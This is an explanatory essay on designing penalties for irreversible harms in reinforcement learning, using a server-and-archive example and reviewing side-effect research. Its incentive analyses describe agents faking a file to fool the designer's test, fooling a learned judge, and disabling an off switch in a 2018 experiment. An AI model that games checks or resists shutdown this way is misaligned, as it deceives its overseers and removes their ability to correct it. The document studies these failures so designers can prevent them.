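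Discounting a one-time cost also makes later harms count for less. At γ = 0.99, a harm on step 50 counts as about 0.6 of an immediate one, so a limit of 0.01 on the discounted risk allows a 1.65% chance of it. When using the undiscounted risk makes learning unstable, Geibel and Wysotzki suggest training with the discounted risk but checking the undiscounted risk against the limit.

In an endless task, the limit can instead apply to the long-run share of time spent in a state, as in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021). For a permanent harm, the expected share of time in the harmed state is again the probability of harm, just as Omidi and colleagues' average reward equals the probability of staying safe.

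A penalty allows more risk when the task reward rises, while a limit does not. If an engineer doubles the value of a job from 10 to 20, an agent facing a penalty of 990 will accept a risk of about 2% instead of 1%, while a limit of 1% stays in force. But a limit also allows the same risk however little the agent gains. If nothing better is available, an agent with a 1% limit will take the full 1% risk for a gain of 0.01, whereas a penalty of 990 would allow a risk of only about one in 100,000 for that gain.

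Geibel and Wysotzki's learning algorithm uses a limit on risk to choose how heavily to weight return against risk. It multiplies the ordinary return by a weight ξ and subtracts the risk. It starts with ξ = 0, which minimizes risk, and raises ξ until the risk in some state exceeds the limit. They tested it on a 6-by-6 grid with error states along two edges, a reward of 1 for reaching either of two goals, and a 21% chance that a move goes the wrong way. The risk limit was 13%. The policy with the highest return exceeded that limit on two ordinary squares. Its average return was 0.46, compared with 0.442 for the safest policy. The algorithm stopped at ξ = 0.64, with every ordinary square under the limit. If return and risk use the same discount factor, a weight of ξ is equivalent to a penalty of 1/ξ, which here is about 1.6.

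### Why a penalty can't reproduce a risk limit

Massiani and colleagues use a two-state example to show that the right penalty for a non-zero risk limit may not exist. The agent starts in a safe state and can stay there for a reward of 0. Its other action leads to failure, with a reward of 1 on the next step and a penalty of p one step later. With γ = 0.1, the reward counts as 0.1 and the penalty as 0.01p. The designer limits the discounted risk to 0.01.

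Suppose the agent chooses once and takes the failing action with probability θ. Its return without the penalty and its discounted risk are both 0.1θ. The best policy within the limit therefore has θ = 0.1, which means the agent fails one time in ten.

With the penalty in place of the limit, the expected return is 0.1θ(1 − 0.1p), which leaves three cases:

- if p is below 10, the best policy always fails;
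- if p is above 10, it never fails;
- if p is exactly 10, every θ from 0 to 1 gives a return of 0.

The required policy is optimal only at p = 10, where the policy that always fails is also optimal. The reward therefore doesn't favor one over the other during training.

The example also shows how misleading a discounted limit can be. A limit of 0.01 permits a 10% chance of failure. An agent that can choose again on every step also meets the limit if it takes the failing action with probability 1/11 each time, even though it is then certain to fail eventually.

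The best policy under a limit on risk often has to randomize between actions, but a problem with only rewards and penalties always has a best policy that doesn't randomize. A penalty can make a mixture as good as the actions it combines, but never strictly better. This difficulty disappears when the limit is zero, because there is nothing to mix and a large enough finite penalty works.

With more options, a penalty can get closer to the limit. Suppose the agent can skip a job, do it carefully for an expected gain of 6 with a 0.5% risk, or do it fast for an expected gain of 10 with a 2% risk. The fast method is best for K below about 267, the careful method for K between 267 and 1,200, and skipping for K above 1,200. Under a 1% risk limit, the best policy uses the fast method a third of the time and the careful method otherwise, for an average gain of 7.33. A penalty that reliably keeps the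 agent within the limit can at best lead it to choose the careful method, for an expected gain of 6.

That shortfall may be acceptable, since few designers want an agent that takes the more dangerous option at random. Geibel and Wysotzki consider only policies that don't randomize, partly to keep the agent predictable. But a penalty can also miss the best policy of that kind. If the careful method gains only 2, the agent scores highest with the fast method when K is below 500 and by skipping when K is above 500. No penalty leads it to choose the careful method, even though that is the best single choice under the limit.

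Calvo-Fullana and colleagues offer a remedy for tasks in which the agent can make up for past behaviour. In their example, the agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in another region. No fixed weights reliably produce this behaviour. Their method adjusts the weights while the agent runs, raising the reward for a neglected region until the agent returns to it. They prove that the long-run shares of time then meet the requirements. This correction comes too late for a permanent harm, because the weight on the archive would rise only after the agent had destroyed it.

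## What the agent has reason to do after the harm

Even a well-sized penalty leaves some chance of harm, so a trained agent will sometimes lose the archive early in an episode. Once a one-time penalty has been applied, it has no effect on later choices. An ongoing penalty continues, but it often has no effect either. Suppose nothing can restore the archive, the task never ends, the penalty per step is c = 3, and γ = 0.99. From the first step after the harm, the discounted penalties add up to 300 whatever the agent does. Subtracting 300 from every policy's return doesn't change how the policies rank, so the agent does best to run the servers as if the penalty didn't exist.

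The ongoing penalty changes the agent's later choices if the agent can affect how long the penalty lasts or how large it is. The agent might end the episode, interfere with the designer's test, restore the archive, or destroy something else.

### Ending the episode

With an ongoing penalty of c = 3 per step and ordinary work worth 1 per step, the agent does better to shut itself down after the harm, as in the archive example. After a one-time penalty, it keeps working.

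The option of stopping also limits how much an ongoing penalty can deter the agent. Valued from the step of the harm, a penalty with c = 3 should reduce the agent's return by 297. If the agent can stop as soon as the archive is gone, it avoids the whole penalty and loses only the 99 it would have earned by working. Erasing the archive for a one-off gain of 150 is then worthwhile, however large c is.

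A designer might want the agent to stop, because whatever caused the loss, such as a misread file path, may cause another, and continued writing can overwrite deleted data that a specialist could have recovered. But an agent that keeps a hospital's servers running should not abandon them because it has lost an archive. An ongoing penalty is an unreliable way to get either behaviour, since the agent stops only if the penalty c exceeds the ordinary reward, which may vary from hour to hour. A designer who wants the agent to stop can have the software end the run when the harm occurs and apply a terminal penalty.

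The designer can keep the ongoing penalty but remove the incentive to stop by adding a final penalty for early shutdown. If the agent shuts down right after the harm, the software subtracts the remaining 300 points of penalty at once. The penalty is then the same whether the agent stops or continues, but continuing also earns it 100 points from ordinary work. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) uses the same arithmetic. In its method, the agent gets a reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable, multiplied by 1 − γ on ordinary steps and by 1 on the last. At γ = 0.99, future tasks worth 100 add either 1 per step forever or 100 at the end, so ending early doesn't change the discounted total.

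### Hiding the harm

An ongoing penalty gives the agent a reason to conceal the harm for as long as the penalty lasts. Suppose the designer's test only checks for a file with the right name and size, and the agent can create a fake in two steps. The agent loses about 8 in reward, 2 for the work and 3 for the penalty at each step, but it ends a penalty that would otherwise total 297.

A one-time penalty doesn't fully remove the motive to hide a loss. Under either penalty, an agent that plans to erase the archive can plant the fake first, so that the test never registers a loss. After an unplanned loss has triggered a one-time penalty, the agent gains nothing by hiding it, but under an ongoing penalty in an endless task, it gains as much by hiding the loss a thousand steps later as on the first step.

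A designer can remove this motive by basing the charge on a record the agent can't change. The training software could note the first loss in a protected log and charge c from then on, whatever the test shows later. This suits a permanent harm, but if somebody could restore the archive, the software would keep charging after a genuine repair. A good fake has the same effect on the test as a genuine repair, so the designer can safely reward repair only if the test can be made to tell them apart.

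Another option is to penalize the action instead of the resulting state. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that research on irreversible actions by language-model agents has mostly tested finished models. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) penalized such actions during training. Before each command runs, a fixed set of rules checks it against the current state and penalizes violations, such as deleting files recursively or dropping a database. The penalty applies once per bad command, and nothing the agent does afterwards can change it.

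Li and Shi trained a small model on tasks that require real shell commands. With the penalty, it averaged 0.66 violations per episode, compared with 3.71 for a model rewarded only for the outcome. It also took about three times as many productive actions. Both models solved only about a tenth of the tasks, so the experiment doesn't show whether the penalty would hold back a more capable agent. In separate runs, an agent given a penalty but no reward for the outcome learned to stop acting.

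They advise against using a learned judge to detect violations, because the agent can learn to fool it. Fixed rules catch only the violations the designer anticipated, so they would miss a script that deletes the archive in an unfamiliar way. Checking whether the archive still exists would detect the loss.

### Undoing the harm

A one-time penalty gives the agent no reason to attempt a repair. Suppose old tapes hold a copy of the archive, and reading them takes 20 steps during which the agent does no other work. If that work earns a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, the agent gives up about 18 in discounted reward to read the tapes. After a one-time penalty of K = 99, restoring the archive gains it nothing. Under the matching ongoing penalty of c = 1 per step, restoring the archive avoids about 82 in later penalties, so the agent reads the tapes.

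The designer can create the same incentive by refunding the one-time penalty. Suppose the software charges K on the step of the harm and returns K when the agent restores the archive k steps later. Valued from the step of the harm, the refund is worth γᵏK, so the net cost is

K − γᵏK = K(1 − γᵏ)

Now suppose the software instead charges c on each of those k steps. The charges total

γc + γ²c + … + γᵏc = γc(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ)

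If c = (1 − γ)K/γ, as in the conversion formula, the ongoing penalty for a harm repaired after k steps has a discounted total of K(1 − γᵏ). A one-time penalty of K that is refunded on repair has the same total, so the two are equivalent however long the repair takes. The one-time penalty works like a deposit, and the ongoing penalty is like the interest the agent loses while the deposit is held.

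With K = 99 and γ = 0.99, which corresponds to c = 1, the cost depends on the delay as follows:

| Steps until repair | Cost with a refund, or with c = 1 | Cost with no refund |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 99 |
| 50 | 39 | 99 |
| 100 | 63 | 99 |
| 300 | 94 | 99 |
| Never | 99 | 99 |

Without discounting, a full refund cancels the one-time penalty K, even if the archive was missing for most of the episode. The agent then has a reason to restore the archive before the episode ends but no reason to hurry. To match an ongoing penalty of c per step, the refund after k steps without the archive has to be K − ck.

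A refund also must not exceed the original penalty by much. If the software subtracts 99 and returns 110 one step later, the agent gains 9.9 each time it destroys and restores the archive, and can repeat this indefinitely. Even with an exact refund, destroying the archive and restoring it one step later carries a net penalty of only 0.99. Such a small penalty is reasonable if the restoration is complete, but if the agent recovers only some of the files, the refund should cover only those.

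An incentive to repair is useful only if repair is possible. Zhai and colleagues argue that the way to make repair possible is to change the agent's tools, for example by adding a cancellation function or moving irreversible steps to the end of a job.

Some penalties are designed so that repairing the harm does not cancel them. In *Learning the Arrow of Time*, Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019) train a network to give each state a score that tends to rise over time when an agent acts at random. Random actions break vases but almost never mend them, so states with more broken vases get higher scores. The penalty is proportional to any rise in the score and ignores any fall. An agent that breaks a vase, mends it and breaks it again is therefore penalized twice, and the penalty gives it no reason to mend the vase a second time.

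Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, combine a one-time penalty with a rollback. The penalty is larger for actions that the agent has rarely been able to reverse within a fixed number of steps. If an action turns out much worse than expected, the software returns the agent to its previous state. On a standard test in which the agent walks along a cliff edge, falls decreased by more than 99.8% and the average return rose by 55%. When the researchers tested the components separately, the rollback was the critical one. A rollback needs a simulator or a saved copy of the earlier state, so the result is little evidence about harms that nobody can reverse.

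### Causing more harm

Suppose the servers hold twenty archives, and the agent gains 4 for each one it erases. The designer uses a single flag, which triggers a one-time penalty of K = 50 when the first archive disappears. The agent loses 46 overall if it erases one archive, but gains 30 if it erases all twenty. Raising K to 100 turns that gain into a loss of 20. But if the agent then loses one archive by accident, it can erase the other nineteen for a gain of 76 with no further penalty.

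An ongoing penalty based on a single flag has the same fault, because c is the same whether one archive is missing or twenty. It also weakens the incentive to repair. If several archives are missing, restoring one gains the agent nothing until it has restored the rest.

Economists call the missing incentive *marginal deterrence*, which means deterring someone who has decided on a smaller offence from committing a larger one. The usual reference is Stigler's *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970). Stigler observed that a thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000. He concluded that the expected punishment should rise with the size of the offence, so that the offender never gains by making it larger.

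For the archives, this means penalizing the agent for each archive it erases. With a penalty of 5 per archive, the agent loses a net 1 by erasing one archive and 20 by erasing all twenty. After an accident, it still loses 1 for each further erasure. The maximum total penalty is 100, the same as with the larger flag, but it is spread over all the archives instead of applied to the first.

The charge does not always have to be proportional to the harm. Mookherjee and Png (1994), in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, found that penalties for minor acts should rise more slowly than the harm, and that some very minor acts should be legal. For serious acts, the answer depended on the relative costs of monitoring and punishment. Training software that can count missing archives can do both easily, so charging the same amount for each one is a reasonable default if the archives are equally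 valuable.

Krakovna and colleagues observed the problem with a single flag in their 2020 experiments. An agent had to collect coins on a grid where boxes blocked the shortest routes, and it received extra reward for being able to return to the starting state. Collected coins disappeared permanently, so the agent lost the extra reward when it collected its first coin. It then pushed boxes where it could not retrieve them. It caused two such side effects per episode with two boxes and three with three boxes, as many as an agent without the extra reward.

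### The side-effect experiments

So far, the designer has known which harm to penalize. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, looked for a penalty that would discourage unnecessary damage of any kind. On every step, it compares the world with a *baseline* state and subtracts an amount proportional to the difference. They tested three baselines:

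- the *starting state*, which is the world as it was when the agent began;
- *inaction*, which is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing from the beginning;
- *stepwise inaction*, which is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action.

They also compared three ways of measuring the difference between the current state and the baseline state. *Unreachability* is the difficulty of getting from the current state back to the baseline, with a maximum of 1 if this is impossible. *Relative reachability* is the average loss of access to all possible states, compared with the baseline. *Attainable utility* is the average change in how well the agent could do on a set of other goals.

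The experiments used three small grid worlds, each with a reward of 50 for completing the task.

- In the sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person. The agent can reach its goal in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt, and the designers want it to leave the dish alone.
- In the vase world, a belt carries a vase towards a drop that will break it. The agent gets its reward for taking the vase off the belt, and the episode lasts 20 steps.
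- In the box world, a box blocks the way. The shortest path pushes it into a corner, where it stays forever. A slightly longer path pushes it to the side, where the agent can still move it. Each move costs 1.

The researchers trained a simple table-based learner for 10,000 episodes with each penalty. They tried eight penalty strengths and kept the one that did best on a hidden score of what the designers wanted. A bad result therefore means the penalty failed at every strength they tried. The good results are somewhat optimistic, because a designer with a real task wouldn't have that score to guide the choice of strength.

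These are the results when reaching a state counts for slightly less the longer it takes (a factor of 0.99 per step) and only losses of access count:

| Measure | Baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Starting state | Left alone | Saved | Stuck in corner |
| Unreachability | Inaction | Left alone | Saved, then broken | Stuck in corner |
| Unreachability | Stepwise inaction | Left alone | Saved | Stuck in corner |
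| Relative reachability | Starting state | Knocked off belt | Saved | Movable |
| Relative reachability | Inaction | Left alone | Saved, then broken | Movable |
| Relative reachability | Stepwise inaction | Left alone | Saved | Movable |

Unreachability fails in the box world for the same reason a single flag does. Pushing the box in either direction makes it impossible to restore the exact starting arrangement, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. Both routes get the maximum penalty of 1, so the agent takes the shorter one. Relative reachability gives a larger penalty for pushing the box into the corner, because that puts more states out of reach.

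In the sushi world, a person eating the dish is an irreversible change. With the starting state as the baseline, relative reachability penalized the agent for this change, so the agent interfered to prevent it. Unreachability avoided the interference only by accident, because the agent could never return to the starting state and the penalty was therefore always 1. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary on DeepMind's safety blog, compares this to a fixed penalty for each move. Such a penalty can encourage the agent to reach the goal sooner, which ends the episode, but the routes with and without interference are equally long, so it favors neither.

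In the vase world, the inaction baseline led the agent to rescue the vase, collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline on every later step. The agent keeps its reward if the vase later breaks, so even a tiny ongoing penalty makes breaking it worthwhile. The same incentive leads an agent to restore a lost archive, except that the baseline here is a world with a broken vase.

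The agent did not offset the rescue when the penalty counted only lost access to states and ignored how long they took to reach. An agent with an intact vase can still break it later, so saving the vase puts nothing out of reach. A penalty for irreversible losses alone can therefore use the inaction baseline without causing offsetting. When the penalty counted gains in access as well as losses, the agent offset the rescue even without discounting.

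### Charging each change once

Stepwise inaction avoids offsetting because it penalizes each change only once. On the step when the agent lifts the vase, the penalty compares lifting it with leaving it there. On the next step, the baseline already includes the rescued vase, so the agent has no further penalty to avoid by putting it back.

However, this baseline misses delayed harm. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact when the two states are compared. By the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add *inaction rollouts*, which simulate the agent doing nothing further from both the current state and the baseline state. The agent immediately receives a penalty equal to the discounted difference between the two simulated futures. If the futures match for two steps and then differ by 1 forever, the penalty is γ², or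 about 0.98 at γ = 0.99. As in the conversion from c to K, the agent receives the penalty for the harm's whole future in a single step.

The 2018 paper favoured this combination, but in 2020 Krakovna and colleagues showed that it removes a useful incentive. In their example, an agent has to leave a house to go to a store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The rollout predicts this when the agent opens the door, so the agent receives a penalty for the broken vase whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once it is outside, the broken vase is the default outcome, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty and closing it does not cancel the earlier one.

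*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting on LessWrong as Vika, 2020) gives a similar example with a car. The agent is penalized for a predicted collision when it accelerates towards a red light with a pedestrian crossing. After that, driving on is the default, and braking would probably be penalized too because it changes what would have happened. Stuart Armstrong replied that the penalty is inconsistent over time.

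She proposes returning to the inaction baseline, which compares the world with one where the agent never left the house. The vase is intact in that world, so the agent has a reason to close the door. To prevent offsetting, the designer changes the task reward so that, in the vase world, the agent receives 1 on every step while the vase is intact, instead of a single reward for lifting it. Putting the vase back would then lose more reward than it avoids in penalties, as long as the ongoing penalty is below 1 per step. If the designer can't change the reward, the software can restart the inaction baseline from the current state whenever the agent earns a task reward.

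The 2020 experiments used this baseline with the reward for future tasks. With an exact calculation, the agent caused no side effects in the worlds with a vase, a single box, or two boxes and coins, and it did not interfere with the sushi. The exact calculation ran out of memory in the three-box world. A neural-network approximation handled all the worlds but was less reliable, with about 0.5 side effects per episode in the two-box world and 1.0 in the three-box world. In the sushi world, adding the baseline reduced interferences per episode from 0.64 to 0.05.

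The choice of baseline can also affect whether an agent allows people to switch it off. In one of the 2018 experiments, the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before the agent reached its goal. With the inaction baseline, it disabled the switch when relative reachability or attainable utility counted only losses, but left it alone when they counted all changes. This is probably because doing nothing leads to shutdown, after which the agent can't reach anything, so disabling the switch only adds options. However, counting all changes also discourages the agent from making improvements. In the comments on Vika's post, Alex Turner, who developed attainable utility, warned that comparing with the current state gives the agent a strong incentive to avoid shutdown.

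### Whose losses count

More recently, *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) still used the stepwise baseline, to avoid penalizing the agent repeatedly for one action. The agent can smash a water vat to free a trapped person, but each blow breaks every vat next to the agent. It took a longer route to free the person without breaking a second, empty vat. The researchers attribute this detour to their full method, which combines a side-effect penalty with a reward for helping others. But about half the vats also survived when the researchers removed the penalty, so the reward alone may explain the detour.

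*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) criticizes the future-task and attainable-utility methods because the options they protect are the agent's own. Turner had conceded a version of this in the 2020 discussion. An agent that breaks a vase on the other side of the planet hardly changes its own options, so it receives almost no penalty. Koen Holtman asked there how a count of lost options could reflect the different values people place on humans, cats and pigeons. Krakovna suggested giving some states more weight than others, and thought an agent might learn the weights by observing how people arrange the world. A designer who already knows which losses matter can set the weights directly, for example by penalizing the loss of a unique research archive more than the loss of a folder of old logs.

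## Making the penalty learnable in training

A penalty of the right size can still take a long time to change what the agent does, because the learning algorithm has to estimate the total penalty for the harm from individual rewards. A one-time penalty puts that total into one large negative reward that rarely occurs, while an ongoing penalty divides it into many small ones that the algorithm has to add up. Training can therefore go very differently under the two penalties even when the best policy is the same.

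### Counting the updates

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps a table of Q-values like the one described earlier. Suppose that c = 1 and γ = 0.99, that ordinary work earns nothing, and that all estimates start at 0. To keep the arithmetic short, treat every state without the archive as a single state with one estimate, Q. Each step spent there changes the estimate by the rule

Q ← Q + α(−c + γQ − Q)

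The *learning rate*, α, is the fraction of the error that each update corrects. With α = 0.1, the first update moves Q from 0 to −0.1 and the second moves it to about −0.2, although the true value is −100. Progress is slow because the target, −1 + 0.99Q, starts at −1 and falls only as Q falls. Each update therefore closes only α(1 − γ), or 0.1%, of the remaining gap to −100, and Q needs about 2,300 updates to reach 90% of its final value.

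With a one-time penalty of K = 99, the target for erasing the archive is −99 from the start. Each update closes 10% of the remaining gap between the estimate and the target, so the estimate reaches 90% of its final value after 22 updates.

| γ | Updates with a one-time penalty | Updates with an ongoing cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 22 | 230 |
| 0.99 | 22 | 2,300 |
| 0.999 | 22 | 23,000 |

The two columns count different events. All 22 updates come from erasures, while the 2,300 come from steps after an erasure, and one long episode could supply all 2,300. The estimate for erasing then has to adjust to what was learned from those steps, which takes further updates from erasures. An algorithm that stores and reuses past steps can make many updates from a single erasure.

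The delay matters most when erasing the archive brings an immediate gain. If the gain is 40, the first erasure under the one-time penalty gives a reward of −59. The estimated value of erasing drops to −5.9, below the 0 for keeping the archive. Under the ongoing penalty, the first erasure raises that estimate to 4. The target for erasing stays positive until the estimate for the harmed state falls below about −40, which takes roughly 520 updates. If each run continues for 50 steps after the erasure and the algorithm uses each step once, the agent will probably erase the archive in at least ten more runs.

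Müller and Kudenko found similarly large differences in Mountain Car, a task where a car must build momentum to climb out of a valley. They added the same constant to the potential of every non-terminal state, which leaves the best policy unchanged, and trained a neural network with several values of the constant. Only two of the values led to policies that solved the task reliably.

### Writing the total into the target

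The designer can keep the penalty ongoing but have the software calculate its total directly, so the algorithm doesn't have to learn it step by step. In the method of Thomas and colleagues, an unsafe state has a reward of −C on every step forever, so its value is −C/(1 − γ). Whenever a step leads to an unsafe state, the software uses that value in place of the network's estimate. With C = 1 and γ = 0.99, the target for the erasure is −99, as with the one-time penalty, so 22 updates are again enough. If an engineer changes γ, the software recalculates the total, whereas a value of K set by hand would be out of date.

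The total is exact only if nothing the agent does after the harm affects its reward. In the server room, ordinary work continues after the harm, so the software should learn the value of that work separately, subtract c/(1 − γ) from it on the step when the harm occurs, and not subtract c again on later steps. If the agent might restore the archive, the fixed total is too large.

The method also reduces the number of real accidents the agent needs to learn from, because much of the training takes place in simulation. After collecting some initial data with random actions, it repeats these steps:

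1. Run the current policy for an episode and store what happened.
2. Train several neural networks on the stored data to predict the next state and reward.
3. Recalculate C from the lowest and highest rewards so far, using the bound given earlier.
4. Start from stored states and simulate ten steps ahead, picking one of the networks at random for each step.
5. Update the value estimates and the policy on a mixture of 10% real and 90% simulated steps.

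The simulation has to be long enough to reach a violation that has become unavoidable, but prediction errors accumulate with every step. Thomas and colleagues tried simulations of five and ten steps, and ten worked slightly better. Their safety proof covers a more cautious algorithm, which assumes the worst next state that any of the networks predicts. That version explored too little in practice, so they averaged over the networks instead. The proof therefore doesn't strictly apply to what they tested.

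The experiments used four simulated robots: the one-legged Hopper, a two-legged cheetah, a four-legged ant and a humanoid. The task reward was for moving forward, with a small deduction for effort. It omitted the usual bonus for staying upright, which would have built safety into the task reward. A violation meant falling over or, for the cheetah, touching the ground with its head. Each violation ended the episode, so the agent never experienced the later penalties, and their total came only from the formula.

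With γ = 0.99 and five random seeds per method, the algorithm earned at least as much reward as four safe-learning methods that do not use predictive models, with a fraction of the violations. The same algorithm with C = 0 learned about as quickly but caused more violations. When Thomas and colleagues set C by hand, larger values led to substantially fewer violations but slower growth in reward. Raising C well above the bound therefore slows learning, even though the best policy is safe at any value above it.

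### When people have to label the harm

PAINT, Xie and colleagues' method, uses the same shortcut where nobody has written a test for the harm. It gives every step into or within an irreversible state a reward of R_min − ε, slightly below the lowest ordinary reward, and moves the value estimate directly towards (R_min − ε)/(1 − γ). With R_min = 0, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that target is −10.

If outcomes are certain, any positive ε is enough, because the penalty starts at the point of no return and so isn't discounted for delay. Uncertain outcomes can require a much larger ε. Suppose safe actions never go wrong, but harmful ones turn out harmless once in 200 times. At γ = 0.99, the worst-case proof then requires an ε larger than the whole range of ordinary rewards.

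A person has to label which states are irreversible, but doesn't have to label every state. Once a run reaches an irreversible state, every later state is also irreversible, so the person can label the middle state of the run, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. A run of 1,000 steps takes about ten labels. When a classifier trained on these labels predicts that the agent is stuck, the agent requests a reset.

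| Task | Irreversible event | Labels | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Falling into a trench | 3,260 | Fixed, every 500 steps |
| Moving a mug on a table | Dropping it out of bounds | 1,021 | 80 |
| Inserting a peg | Dropping it off the table | 2,083 | 124 |
| Running cheetah | Flipping onto its back | 8,748 | About 750 |

In the cheetah task, a comparison method that received a label at each of 3 million steps needed about as many resets as PAINT. In the mug and peg tasks, PAINT needed roughly one reset every 25,000 steps.

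The classifier can also mislead the agent. In the maze, it marked almost everything away from the path to the goal as irreversible, including places the agent could leave. This helped there because it kept the agent on the useful path, but an agent that runs servers needs many different routes. Xie and colleagues prove a limit on how much return the agent can lose to such errors, and the limit is lower for a smaller ε. But it is too loose to help choose ε. With rewards between 0 and 1, ε = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and a classifier error of 1%, the limit is 220, more than twice the largest possible difference between two returns.

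### What a very large penalty does to training

The update counts favor a large, immediate penalty, but they come from a table in which each estimate is separate. In a neural network, one update changes the estimates for many states, so a few extreme targets can disturb the rest. *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control* (2026) compared three rewards for a Franka robot arm that had to stay at a target. Two of them included a penalty on squared velocity error:

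| Penalty | Longest time at the target | Error of the value estimates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.58 seconds | 0.5 |
| Uncapped | 0.008 seconds | 1,090 |
| Squared error capped at 4 | 9.46 seconds | 149 |

These figures come from one random seed, though tests with five seeds also showed that the cap restored much of the lost performance. The penalty applied on every step, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about rare harms. Capping the penalty for a harm is a poor remedy, because it changes K and therefore the risk the agent accepts.

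A large penalty can also make the agent too timid. Suppose a maintenance command earns 10 but destroys the archive one time in a hundred, with K = 500. The command is worth using because its expected reward is 4.9. With a learning rate of 0.1, seven successes raise the agent's estimate of the command's value from 0 to 5.2, and one failure then lowers it to −45. It takes 17 more successes to make the estimate positive again, and until then the agent tries the command only when it explores at random.

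The opposite problem is that the penalty can wear off. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) observed in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* that once an agent avoids a harm, newer experience replaces the records of that harm in the software's memory. Nothing then keeps the network's estimate of the harmful action's value low, and the agent drifts back to the harm.

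In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained an agent to play the video game Pong and defined moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen as a catastrophe. The agent never stopped causing catastrophes, even though the penalty was larger than the best total score and so outweighed anything the agent could gain. Making the target reflect the full harm would not have solved this, because the target only matters when the training data include the harm.

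One remedy is to keep those records permanently. Lipton and colleagues stored the states that came shortly before each catastrophe and trained a second network to predict danger, drawing half of its examples from that store. The agent's penalty was proportional to the predicted danger. Saunders and colleagues instead had a person block harmful actions for the first 4.5 hours, after which a classifier trained on the person's decisions took over. The agents caused no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders, and in Road Runner the death rate fell from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001.

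### When the software clips the reward

Clipping helps keep value estimates stable, but it can also cap K without warning. If rewards are clipped to between −1 and 1, a one-time penalty of 99 counts as only 1. An agent that gains 0.5 on every later step by erasing the archive, a discounted total of 49.5 at γ = 0.99, then has reason to erase it. The matching ongoing penalty of c = 1 is not clipped if the ordinary reward is between 0 and 1, so the two penalties are equivalent on paper but not in training. Saunders and colleagues had this problem in Space Invaders because their algorithm clipped rewards, which prevented them from making the penalty larger than the total return.

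Clipping can also make penalties too strong. In the game Pitfall, small penalties are common and large rewards are rare. *Go-Explore* (2019) reports that clipping made avoiding penalties so important relative to earning rewards that learning became nearly impossible. Multiplying every reward by 0.001 instead kept the numbers small and preserved their ratios, and learning succeeded. K can be scaled the same way, but if K is 10,000 times an ordinary reward, scaling it down to 1 leaves ordinary rewards of 0.0001, which may be too small for a network to distinguish.

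Clipping a shaping term causes a different error, because the terms no longer cancel. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limited each shaping reward for a language-model agent to between −0.3 and 0.3. In its example, the agent breaks something, repairs it and checks the repair. Clipping reduces the single large loss from the breakage to 0.3, but the smaller rewards for repairing and checking count in full, so the agent gains 0.3 for returning to where it started. In 57,600 training runs on simulated household tasks, such cycles occurred in 1.2% to 1.5% of runs, and on average clipping removed slightly more reward than it added. The loophole was small there, but an agent that can delete and restore files could use it repeatedly.

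The paper also describes a version that carries the clipped remainder forward to later steps, but none of the reported results use it. With K = 99 and a limit of 1 per step, this would split the one-time penalty into 99 penalties of 1 each. At γ = 0.99 their discounted total would be only about 63, and if the episode ended early, the agent would avoid the rest.

### Raising the penalty gradually

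Lipton and colleagues found that training with large penalties was more stable when the penalties started at zero and increased linearly to full strength over many episodes. Knox and colleagues suggest the same approach for cars that would otherwise learn to stay parked.

However, the agent has reason to cause the harm until the penalty exceeds the gain. If K rises from 0 to 99 over 100,000 steps and erasing the archive gains 40, erasing it increases total reward for the first 40,000 steps. The agent may learn to erase the archive and then have to unlearn it. That is acceptable in a simulator but not on servers people are using.

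Stored experience can also contain outdated penalties. If the software saves each penalty at its original value and keeps the last 50,000 steps, the saved penalties average about 74 when K reaches 99. Lipton and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the current penalty each time they calculate a target.

Newer systems adjust the schedule to the agent's progress. Bahrpeyma describes Reward Training Wheels, a 2025 system in which a "teacher" program changes the weights of auxiliary rewards as the agent improves. It outperformed hand-designed rewards in simulated navigation and in off-road driving with a physical vehicle. For a permanent harm, the designer should still fix the final penalty in advance, because a program that chooses weights to improve task performance might set that penalty low.

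### Withdrawing extra guidance

Another option is to leave the penalty alone and add temporary guidance. For instance, the designer could keep an ongoing cost of c = 1 and add the shaping term from the ledger early in training, so that the full −99 arrives on the step of the harm. The software then reduces the weight of that term, w, from 1 to 0. The potential then changes during training, so Bahrpeyma's rule for changing potentials applies, and the term on each step is

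γw_newΦ(s′) − w_oldΦ(s)

where w_old and w_new are the weights on arrival in the old and new states. Multiplying the whole term by w instead does not preserve the best policy. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of −100, that shortcut adds about 0.01 to the cost of each harmed step if the weight falls to zero over 10,000 steps. If it falls over 100 steps, the error is 0.99 per step, which almost doubles c. None of the schedule-based methods in Bahrpeyma's 2026 comparison uses the correct form. The review also found no method that both adjusts its shaping by measured performance and guarantees the same best policy.

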